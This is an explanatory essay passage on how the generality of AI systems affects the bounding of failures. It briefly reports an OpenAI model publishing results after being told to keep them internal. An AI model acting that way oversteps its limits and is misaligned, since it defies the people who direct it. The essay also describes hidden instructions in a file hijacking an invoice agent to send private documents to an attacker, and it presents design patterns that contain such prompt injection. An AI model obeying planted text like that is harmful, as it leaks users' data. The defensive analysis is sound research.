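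It's debatable whether the models did anything wrong. Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, although their table shows Llama-3 recommending aspirin for an opioid overdose, which isn't a standard treatment. Some of the advice was what any bystander should do, such as calling an ambulance. Following the rule against directives during a cardiac arrest could have done more harm than breaking it. But a company that has promised a regulator its product won't give directives needs it to follow that rule in emergencies too, which is when the models broke it most often.

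Weissman told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that it is very hard to keep a language model to the use a regulator approved it for. He thought it would probably be easier to create a new kind of approval for general medical decision support, but added that nobody yet knows how to ensure safety across such a broad range of uses.

Newer models may follow such rules better than these two did, but OpenAI's long-running model still posted its results publicly after the company had told it to keep them internal. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, make a legal argument that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health has no real safeguards against large-scale use outside its intended purpose, and they want the FDA to intervene. They did not test the product.

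### Fine-tuning and topic filters

A company can also fine-tune the model on its one task. This usually makes the model better at the task but doesn't remove its other abilities. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that when a provider adapts a general-purpose model to a single medical job, the model's remaining general abilities conflict with the way EU device law manages risk, which requires the provider to define and estimate the product's risks. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the task. For example, GPT-4o expressed alarming opinions about humanity after it was fine-tuned on examples of insecure code.

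Filters are the remaining option. For a furniture retailer's chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a second program that checks whether each question is about furniture. They expect it to block some legitimate questions without making the chatbot much less useful. But if the second program is itself a language model, users can manipulate it too.

In a stricter version, the developers write a list of requests that an ordinary customer might make, and the chatbot acts only on messages close enough to something on the list. The developers will forget some reasonable requests, and the chatbot will refuse those.

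The retailer is in a much better position than the developer of a general assistant. Both have incomplete lists, but the retailer's is a list of permitted requests, so a customer whose request is missing has to phone the shop. The general assistant's developer has a list of hazards, and any hazard missing from it can hurt somebody.

### Removing the means to leave

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the strongest case for structural narrowing. They doubt that anyone can give general-purpose agents reliable guarantees against prompt injection while the agents and their defences rely on the current kind of language model. Such an agent has powerful tools and must read whatever its tasks require, including text from strangers. Training and filters make attacks harder but don't rule them out.

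They think an agent built for one application can do better if its designers ensure that untrusted text the agent has read cannot trigger any action with harmful consequences. The designers assume that an attacker can fool the model, and they design the system to limit what the attacker can achieve by doing so.

One of their examples is an agent that finds this month's invoices on a computer and emails them to the accounts department. In the obvious design, one model reads all the files and has access to email. A single file with hidden instructions could make it collect private documents and send them to an attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues divide the work instead:

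1. Ordinary software starts a separate copy of the model for each file. The copy has no tools and sees no other file.
2. Each copy answers one question, whether its file contains an invoice. The software accepts only "yes" or "no".
3. The software collects the files marked "yes".
4. Another model writes and sends the email.

Suppose one of 400 files is malicious. Its hidden instructions can take over the copy of the model that reads it, but that copy can only output "yes" or "no", and the other 399 answers are unaffected. At worst, the accounts department receives a file that isn't an invoice, which the attacker could have achieved anyway by sending in a fake invoice.

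The guarantee depends on step 4, where the last model has to work from the list of answers and attach the files without reading them. If it read them, the hidden instructions would reach a model that can send email. The guarantee also covers only attacks, so a copy of the model can still mistake a receipt for an invoice, and somebody has to measure how often that happens.

A product that accepts only a yes-or-no answer about an invoice limits the model's output almost as much as possible, but the model itself is just as general. It could still translate the invoice or write a poem about it, though the software would discard anything other than a yes or no.

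### What the restrictions cost

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer six such patterns and apply them to ten products. They describe the loss of usefulness in words and don't measure it. Some of their designs are below:

| Product | Restriction | What can still go wrong | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service chatbot | It chooses from a few fixed actions | It chooses the wrong one | Help with anything nobody planned for |
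| Assistant that emails today's calendar to the user's boss | It fixes its steps before it reads the calendar | A malicious calendar entry changes the text of the email | Tasks in which the next step depends on what the assistant reads |
| Chatbot for medicine leaflets | It only highlights passages in the leaflet | It leaves out a relevant warning | Answers worded for the question |
| Programming agent | It sees other people's code only as a strictly formatted list of functions | Very little, if the format is strict enough | Explanations and examples |

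An email assistant that fixes its steps in advance should lose little usefulness, because the user's request usually determines what to do, and a stranger's message shouldn't change it. The programming agent loses much more, because programmers learn how to use unfamiliar code largely from explanations and examples, which this agent doesn't get.

The leaflet design would also suit an airline. A chatbot that could only display sentences from the bereavement page could not have invented a 90-day rule. It would have been less engaging, though, and could still have shown Moffatt the wrong sentences.

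A broad product may be able to have some of the same protection. In one of the six patterns, the agent writes a short computer program for each new request before it reads any untrusted text, and ordinary software then runs the program. Such an agent could serve many purposes and be narrow only for one request at a time, so the guarantees may not depend on the product being narrow. But the pattern works only when the agent can plan a task before seeing the material. It can't do that when a user asks it to read a long email thread and do whatever seems sensible, and people want general assistants partly for requests like that.

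### Making the model itself narrow

All these products still contain a general-purpose model. Companies could avoid the problem by using a model that has only the skills the product needs. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied two ways to make such a model: training it on a narrow task from the start and cutting down a general model.

They write that the most competent AI systems in any domain are now general ones. This overlooks narrow systems such as AlphaFold and KataGo, but it's fair for most work done in language. They wanted to know whether there is a reason for this pattern.

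To find out, the researchers invented a puzzle. A small neural network receives a string of 64 ones and zeros and has to determine whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Four basic tasks each use a different group of four positions, and a combined task uses all 16. The combined task is easy for anyone who can do the basic ones. For example, if three of the groups contain an odd number of ones and the fourth an even number, the total is odd.

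Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on all five tasks, and 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks they trained on the combined task alone did. The narrow skill apparently depended on simpler skills that the networks didn't learn from the narrow training data.

Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and don't know how often real tasks resemble it. Driving clearly doesn't, since a self-driving car doesn't have to be trained on a library of text. Reading a contract may be closer to the puzzle, because it draws on grammar, arithmetic and some idea of how people cheat each other.

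The other route starts with a general network and removes the parts that the wanted task doesn't need. This is called *pruning*. For each neuron, Michaud and colleagues calculated

s = |L − L′|,

where L is the network's average error on the wanted task and L′ is the error after removing that neuron. They removed the neurons with the lowest scores first. If each skill had its own neurons, this would leave the wanted skill and delete the others.

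Researchers trained networks on two combined skills, then pruned them to keep only one. After they had removed as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little retraining could often restore part of the unwanted one. In some networks, though, the two skills did separate.

They got a cleaner separation by training the network further before pruning it. During this training, the network minimised

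L + λR, where R = Σ √(Σ θ²).

The inner sum covers the connection strengths θ of one neuron, and the outer sum covers all the neurons. The penalty R favors networks that leave whole neurons unused, and λ sets the strength of that preference. After this treatment, they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

They then tried two less artificial tasks, recognising handwritten even digits and predicting the next piece of text in Python programs. For the second, they pruned a small language model from Meta. On both tasks, pruning gave a better small model for a given amount of data than training from scratch or *distillation*, which trains a small model to imitate a large one's outputs.

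For the language model, removing neurons at random worked about as well, after retraining, as removing the ones with the lowest scores. The scores in this experiment came from a quicker estimate. If the model had one set of neurons for Python and another for everything else, random removal should have been much worse. The result suggests that the skills are spread through the whole network, or at least that this method can't find the boundary between them.

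Michaud and colleagues didn't test what the pruned digit and language models could still do outside their narrow tasks. That test matters most for safety, and they list its absence as a limitation. They found an efficient way to make a small model that predicts Python well, but their results don't show whether that model can still do anything else.

Developers can also leave unwanted subjects out of the training data, but Feakins and colleagues thought there was too much data to remove all the material relevant to weapons. The parity puzzle suggests another difficulty, because a dangerous ability and a useful one may depend on the same simple skills. For example, a chemistry tutor and a poisoner both need to know how reactions work. Even a model that never read about a subject may be able to work from a document that a user supplies.

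Michaud and colleagues leave open whether a general model is a large collection of separate skills or whether its abilities come from one general way of solving problems. If the skills are separate, engineers should in principle be able to copy out the few they want. Otherwise, a narrow model as strong as a general one may be hard to build.

### Ranking the safeguards

People often call all these measures "guardrails". The University of York's *AI Guardrails* (2024), a white paper, questions whether that idea is too simple, and turns to safety engineering for more specific ways to control the risks of general-purpose AI. The ISO/IEC order of preference for ordinary safeguards carries over to narrowing fairly easily:

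| Rank | Examples | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Design change | The product can't send email, or can answer only "yes" or "no" | Ordinary software working correctly |
| Guard | A topic filter, or a person who approves each action | The guard noticing the problem |
| Instruction | "Discuss only furniture", or a disclaimer | The model or the user obeying |

A system can also require a person to approve each action, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe ones. Approval also helps less when the user can't judge the action, for example when a file assistant proposes a command that only a programmer would understand.

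Fine-tuning is harder to classify. A company might present it as a design change because it changes the product, but the model keeps its other abilities and the limit still depends on how the model behaves. That makes fine-tuning closer to an instruction. Pruning would belong in the top row if somebody could show that it had permanently removed the unwanted abilities.

### Which bounds come back

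Behavioural narrowing helps most in estimating the *rate* of failure. A company that sells a scribe to hospitals knows roughly who will use it and for what, so it can run a trial, as IDx did. The measured rate will hold for people who use the product as intended if the trial included the situations they will meet. The medical advice test shows how easily a trial could miss one. GPT-4 followed its rule in all 25 answers about preventive care, which by the rule of three would put its rate of violations below 12%. With the same instructions, it broke the rule in every answer about emergencies.

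Telling a general model to stick to one subject doesn't limit the kinds of failure or their severity. A furniture store's chatbot that can write any text can still fail in ways unrelated to furniture. The car dealer's chatbot was harmless because it couldn't sign anything, and the instruction to stick to cars didn't contribute to that.

Structural narrowing restores a list of the kinds of failure, although a coarse one. The invoice agent can include a file it should have left out or leave out one it should have included, and whoever designs the last step can list what might go wrong with the email. The list covers the results of mistakes and attacks that nobody has thought of yet, although it doesn't explain why the model makes a mistake. Measuring how often the failures happen still requires a trial, but structure makes the trial easier to run because a yes-or-no answer is quicker to check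 than a page of advice.

The cap on *severity* works well for the invoice agent, since the worst result is that the accounts department gets the wrong files. It works less well for the leaflet chatbot, because a patient who doesn't see a warning may take a dangerous combination of drugs. It can fail completely where a correct output is itself dangerous, as with the nerve agents that MegaSyn proposed.

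## How much of the difficulty comes from generality

An agent that sorts a company's invoices and a chatbot that will discuss anything can run on the same model, and the agent is much easier to assure. But besides being narrower, the agent has very little power to act. To find out how much of the difficulty comes from breadth, researchers would have to vary breadth, capability and agency one at a time.

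### One dose, four systems

Suppose a hospital patient needs vancomycin, an antibiotic. Too little leaves the infection untreated, and too much can damage the kidneys. Staff could get the dose from any of four invented systems:

| System | How it works | Main change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Multiplies the patient's weight by 15 mg per kg, so 80 kg gives 1,200 mg | |
| Predictor | Uses a network trained on past patients' records and returns a number of milligrams | Capability |
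| Chatbot | Uses a general-purpose model and answers in text | Breadth |
| Agent | Uses the same model and can order the drug from the pharmacy | Agency |

**Stating the use** takes one line for the calculator: a first dose of vancomycin for an adult. The same line works for the predictor, with a note of which patients the records came from. It doesn't work for the chatbot because the chatbot's use is so broad. The people asking about vancomycin include a student, a vet and the patient's son, and most users are asking about something else. Moving from the chatbot to the agent adds less difficulty, because the hospital decides which orders the agent may place and can write them down.

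A pharmacist can list the calculator's failures by reading its formula. For example, staff might enter pounds instead of kilograms, or use the formula for someone whose kidneys are failing. The predictor's failures are harder to list because nobody can read its rule. It may have learned that patients who had blood taken at 3 a.m. needed unusual doses, when only very ill patients had blood taken then. This difficulty comes from the rule being learned, not from capability itself, though learned rules and greater capability often come together. The predictor still returns one number, so it can only fail by giving a dose that is too high, a dose that is too low, or no answer. The chatbot can also give the right dose of the wrong drug, cite a guideline that doesn't exist, or agree with a user who suggests 12,000 mg. The agent adds failures that unfold over time, such as ordering twice because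 the first confirmation was slow.

**Estimating the rate** is easy for the calculator. An engineer can check all 1,701 possible weights between 30 and 200 kg in steps of 0.1 kg, although she still won't know how often staff mistype one. The predictor needs a trial. If a thousand patients went through it without a dangerous dose, the hospital could estimate by the rule of three that the rate for similar patients is below 0.3%. The hospital could run the same trial on the chatbot, with staff asking in a fixed form of words, and get an equally good figure, but that figure wouldn't apply to the question the son types at home. Testing the agent takes more work because each test has to cover a whole order, including slow confirmations and missing records.

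A software check that rejects doses above 3,000 mg limits the severity of errors equally well for the calculator and the predictor, however capable the predictor is. It helps with the chatbot only when the answer passes through the hospital's software, and the answer the son gets doesn't. The pharmacy can apply the same limit to the agent's orders, but if no nurse looks at the number any more, a dose of 2,900 mg for a patient who needed 900 mg will go through.

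In this example, breadth matters most for stating the system's use and estimating its failure rate, while agency matters most for the severity of failures. A narrow system can have agency too. The MiniMed 670G, an insulin pump that the FDA approved in 2016, adjusts a patient's background insulin every five minutes without the patient's confirmation. A bad enough error could kill the patient, but the maker could still state the use, run a trial and limit how much insulin the pump delivers. Agency made errors more dangerous without making the earlier steps much harder, because the pump controls one drug for one patient.

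### Looking for a safe range of easy questions

The hospital's job would be easier if the chatbot never failed on simple questions, because staff could then check only its answers to the hard ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for a range of simple questions on which models never failed. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families.

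The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science, and tasks such as extracting the domain from an email address. Each question also had an estimate of how hard people expected it to be, expressed as the percentage of ordinary people who would fail it. The estimate for rearranging "efe" into a word was 18%.

Larger and more heavily trained models answered more questions correctly, but they still failed on some of the easiest. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. It came close to having a safe range of difficulty only in science, where it was almost perfect on the easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions. Newer models also declined to answer much less often, and in many cases they gave confident wrong answers instead. Volunteers who checked the answers reliably caught errors only on easy additions and many of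 the anagrams.

All 32 models would attempt almost any text task, so the study mostly compared models of different capability but similar breadth. Greater capability didn't produce the steep curve that would have made a general system easy to predict. But Zhou and colleagues left out models that use other programs or reason at length before answering, and both kinds are now common.

Later models have improved, but the problem remains. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues posted dozens of similar failures by OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others, though hand-picked examples can't show how common such failures are. Some apparent failures were actually mistakes in the tests. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) corrected questions from 15 popular benchmarks, and leading models still got some elementary maths problems wrong.

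A model can fail an easy question because it looks like a hard one. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words or numbers to make each one trivial. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The chameleons can never all become the same colour. The easy version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon. Models that did well on the original puzzles tended to fail the easy versions, often by repeating the reasoning for the original. They did better when the same easy problem was about football fans.

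By 2026 the best models had something close to a safe range on at least one very simple task. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models on counting identical items in a row. Claude Fable 5 was right at almost every length up to 317 items and then failed abruptly. Errors also occurred within the safe range. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model's first mistake was an isolated slip rather than the start of the collapse. The limit also depended on the format. One leading model could count the letter "a" up to 89 times with commas in between, but only up to 19 with section signs (§), so a claim that it counts reliably up to 89 would have to specify commas.

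Pictures are harder still. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual puzzles that people find easy, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 puzzles (about 11%). The models mostly solved different puzzles, so one model's successes were little help in predicting another's.

### Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

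An assessor who could predict which questions a model would get wrong wouldn't need a safe range. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, try to make such predictions by rating what each question demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o rated the questions from written instructions, and its ratings agreed well with those of a small group of people.

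One model from DeepSeek shows why this might work. It scored 90.5% on a set of school maths problems and 13.3% on a set of olympiad problems, although both sets are presented as tests of mathematical reasoning. The school problems typically rate about 2 for the quantitative reasoning they require, and the olympiad problems around 4 or 5. The model's level is 4.5, meaning that it succeeds half the time at that rating.

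The team rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and ran 15 language models on them. For each model, they trained a simple program to predict from the ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. The score in the table is the probability that the program assigns a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| What the program was tested on | Score | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates |
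|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Tasks missing from its training data | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Whole benchmarks missing from its training data | 0.75 | 4 points |

On new benchmarks, the program kept about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. This comes fairly close to measuring how much worse an assessor predicts on unfamiliar uses. The result is encouraging for people who think breadth is manageable, because nobody had to list the new tasks beforehand.

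Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a plain-language summary of the work, claims about 88% accuracy on new tasks. But in the paper, 0.88 is GPT-4o's score on familiar tasks, and it isn't a percentage of correct predictions.

More capable models were not consistently easier or harder to predict. In the preprint of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o was the easiest model to predict on familiar tasks, ahead of both the weakest models and the stronger o1. On new benchmarks, the score fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for models that reason at length and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The team suspects that the strongest models faced too few really hard questions for the program to learn where they fail.

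Every question in the set has a right answer, but much of what people ask an assistant doesn't. The program also predicts only whether an answer will be wrong, not how much harm it will do. In the hospital, it might predict that the chatbot will probably get the dose wrong, but it wouldn't distinguish a wrong answer of 1,300 mg from one of 12,000 mg.

Buyers can still compare models on how predictable their errors are, as well as on average scores. *PredictaBoard* (2025) proposes ranking language models paired with programs that predict their errors. A hospital might sensibly prefer a model that is right 90% of the time and whose errors can be predicted to one that is right 95% of the time but fails without warning.

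### Stronger models make different mistakes

Studies that sort failures by kind also help isolate the effect of capability. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* gave seven general models difficult cases with stomach and bowel symptoms and sorted 928 wrong answers by cause. Lack of medical knowledge explained 19% of GPT-3.5's errors and 32% of Gemini 1.0 Pro's, but 4% of GPT-4o's and none of the errors by two Claude models. The stronger models' mistakes came mostly from ignoring or misreading an important clue.

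*Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when models had to write logical rules for answering questions about images. Five weaker models sometimes failed completely, for instance by calling tools with malformed names or never writing usable rules. Four leading models failed only on individual questions, and most of GPT-5's failures were on questions its rules didn't cover.

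As general models get more capable, some crude kinds of failure disappear. Those that remain may be harder to spot. For example, a doctor will notice a missing diagnosis code sooner than a plausible diagnosis that overlooks one symptom.

Some failures do require generality, but their frequency can vary from one general model to another. In *Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models for Multilingual Pathology Report Generation*, the general model Gemma2:27b put stray Chinese characters into 14 of 125 draft reports and irrelevant text into 102. A program that only fills in a template couldn't make either error. Qwen2:72b, also a general model, produced no stray Chinese and added irrelevant text only twice.

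### Specialists against generalists

In medicine, specialised models often fail at least as much as general ones at the same job, which is evidence against the idea that breadth makes a system unreliable. The review *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) reports that general-purpose models gave answers free of invented content a median of 76.6% of the time, against 51.3% for models specialised in medicine. The two groups were only 3.5 percentage points apart on medical exam questions, so a buyer comparing exam results would have missed most of the difference.

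*Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) finds that specialists have the clearest advantage when neither model has been adapted and the images are of a type the specialist was trained on. After light adaptation, general models often matched or beat specialists, and they may cope better with unfamiliar types of image. The paper describes current specialists as typically small and not optimised for reasoning, so a large general model may beat a small specialist because of its size.

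Robotics offers a cleaner comparison, because researchers can give broadly and narrowly trained programs the same physical tasks. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) compared robot-control programs trained on a single task with one that first learned many tasks and then received further training on the task in question. The table shows on how many tasks the broadly trained program was better by a statistically significant margin:

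| Conditions | Simulated tasks | Real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 16 | 2 of 3 |
| Changed from training | 10 of 16 | 2 of 5 |

In simulation, broad training helped most when conditions changed, which is when engineers have the least test data to rely on. Without further training on the task, the broadly trained program was no better overall in simulation and was worse on real robots in normal conditions.

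This counts against the idea that breadth always makes failures harder to bound, but broad training is different from broad use. The robot program was trained broadly, but each test used it for a narrow task that the engineer could still write down. A hospital that fine-tunes a general model for vancomycin doses may get the same benefit, whereas a public chatbot has both broad training and broad use.

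### Robots with more than one job

Robot makers faced this distinction before chatbot makers did, because an industrial arm is fairly general. It can weld, paint or stack boxes, depending on the tool at its end. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, therefore has one part for the robot and another for the *application*, which includes the tool, the object it handles, the fences and the people nearby. An arm that is harmless with a sponge could kill someone with a knife, so only an application can be shown to be safe for working alongside people. The 2025 edition dropped the term "collaborative robot" for this reason.

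Humanoid robots are harder to fit into this arrangement because they are sold on their ability to switch between jobs. In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. The standard addresses the special hazard of falling. An emergency stop usually cuts power to a robot arm's motors while brakes hold the arm in place, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on the person who pressed the button. A legged robot with only one job would have the same problem, so this part of the difficulty comes from the robot's body rather than its generality.

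Early users dealt with the breadth by giving the robots narrow jobs. When Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit started commercial work at a warehouse in Georgia in 2024, it moved plastic containers in an area separated from people. An engineer could assess that job like any other. A household robot that does whatever its owner asks would have no specific application to assess, and the part of ISO 10218 that covers applications depends on having one.

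### Why nobody can give a percentage

It would be convenient to say that breadth causes, for example, 40% of the difficulty. The trouble is that the properties don't simply add up. Suppose the hospital counted dangerous doses that reached patients each year, with these invented results:

| | A person places the order | The system places the order |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow predictor | 2 | 10 |
| General model | 6 | 60 |

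Going from the narrow predictor with a person to the general agent adds 58 dangerous doses. If the hospital switches to the general model first, breadth adds 4 of them, or 7%. If it first lets the predictor place orders and then switches to the general model, breadth adds 50, or 86%. Both figures are correct. The Shapley value from game theory averages the two orders and gives breadth 47%, but the hospital can't prevent 47% of the harm by fixing breadth alone.

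The share also depends on which systems someone compares, even with real data. Dai and Fan tested how far 16 models could count, using 11 ways of writing the items. They attribute 77% of the variation in the results to the model and 6% to the format. Among six models with similar abilities, those shares were 39% and 30%. If the shares vary this much for counting, a single figure for all of AI wouldn't mean much.

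Burden and Hernández-Orallo conclude that capability, generality and control also all seem to affect each other, but that nobody knows by how much. They point out that a system with more control over its surroundings gains new possible actions, which can make it more capable and let it work in new domains. Specialising may have the opposite effect, by leaving fewer computing resources for other tasks.

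A fair test would also have to hold other properties constant. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues list several, such as whether a system can send output only in turn or at any moment, and whether it changes in response to feedback. Real products seldom differ in just one property. The leading assistants, for example, are broad, capable and increasingly connected to tools. Systems that are high on only one property, such as GPT-2 and AlphaFold, don't help because people don't ask them the same questions.

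Several comparisons that would help are still missing:

- a specialist and a general model with equal skill at the same language task, with their failures sorted by kind and by harm;
- one general model offered to some people for a single use and to others for anything, with the failure rate for that use measured in both groups;
- the same model doing the same work with and without permission to act;
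- accident records for many systems, sorted by breadth, capability and agency.

Average scores wouldn't be enough to compare the reliability of broad and narrow systems. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into whether a system behaves the same way each time, copes when conditions change, recognises when it is likely to fail, and causes only limited harm when it does fail. A broad system could be worse than a narrow one at coping with change but better at recognising when it is likely to fail, and an average would hide both differences.

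The comparison of systems with and without permission to act is probably the easiest to run. A company that already runs an agent could make it ask a person before every action for a random half of its users, then count the serious failures in each group. Breadth would be harder to test this way, because people who have a general assistant don't stick to one use.
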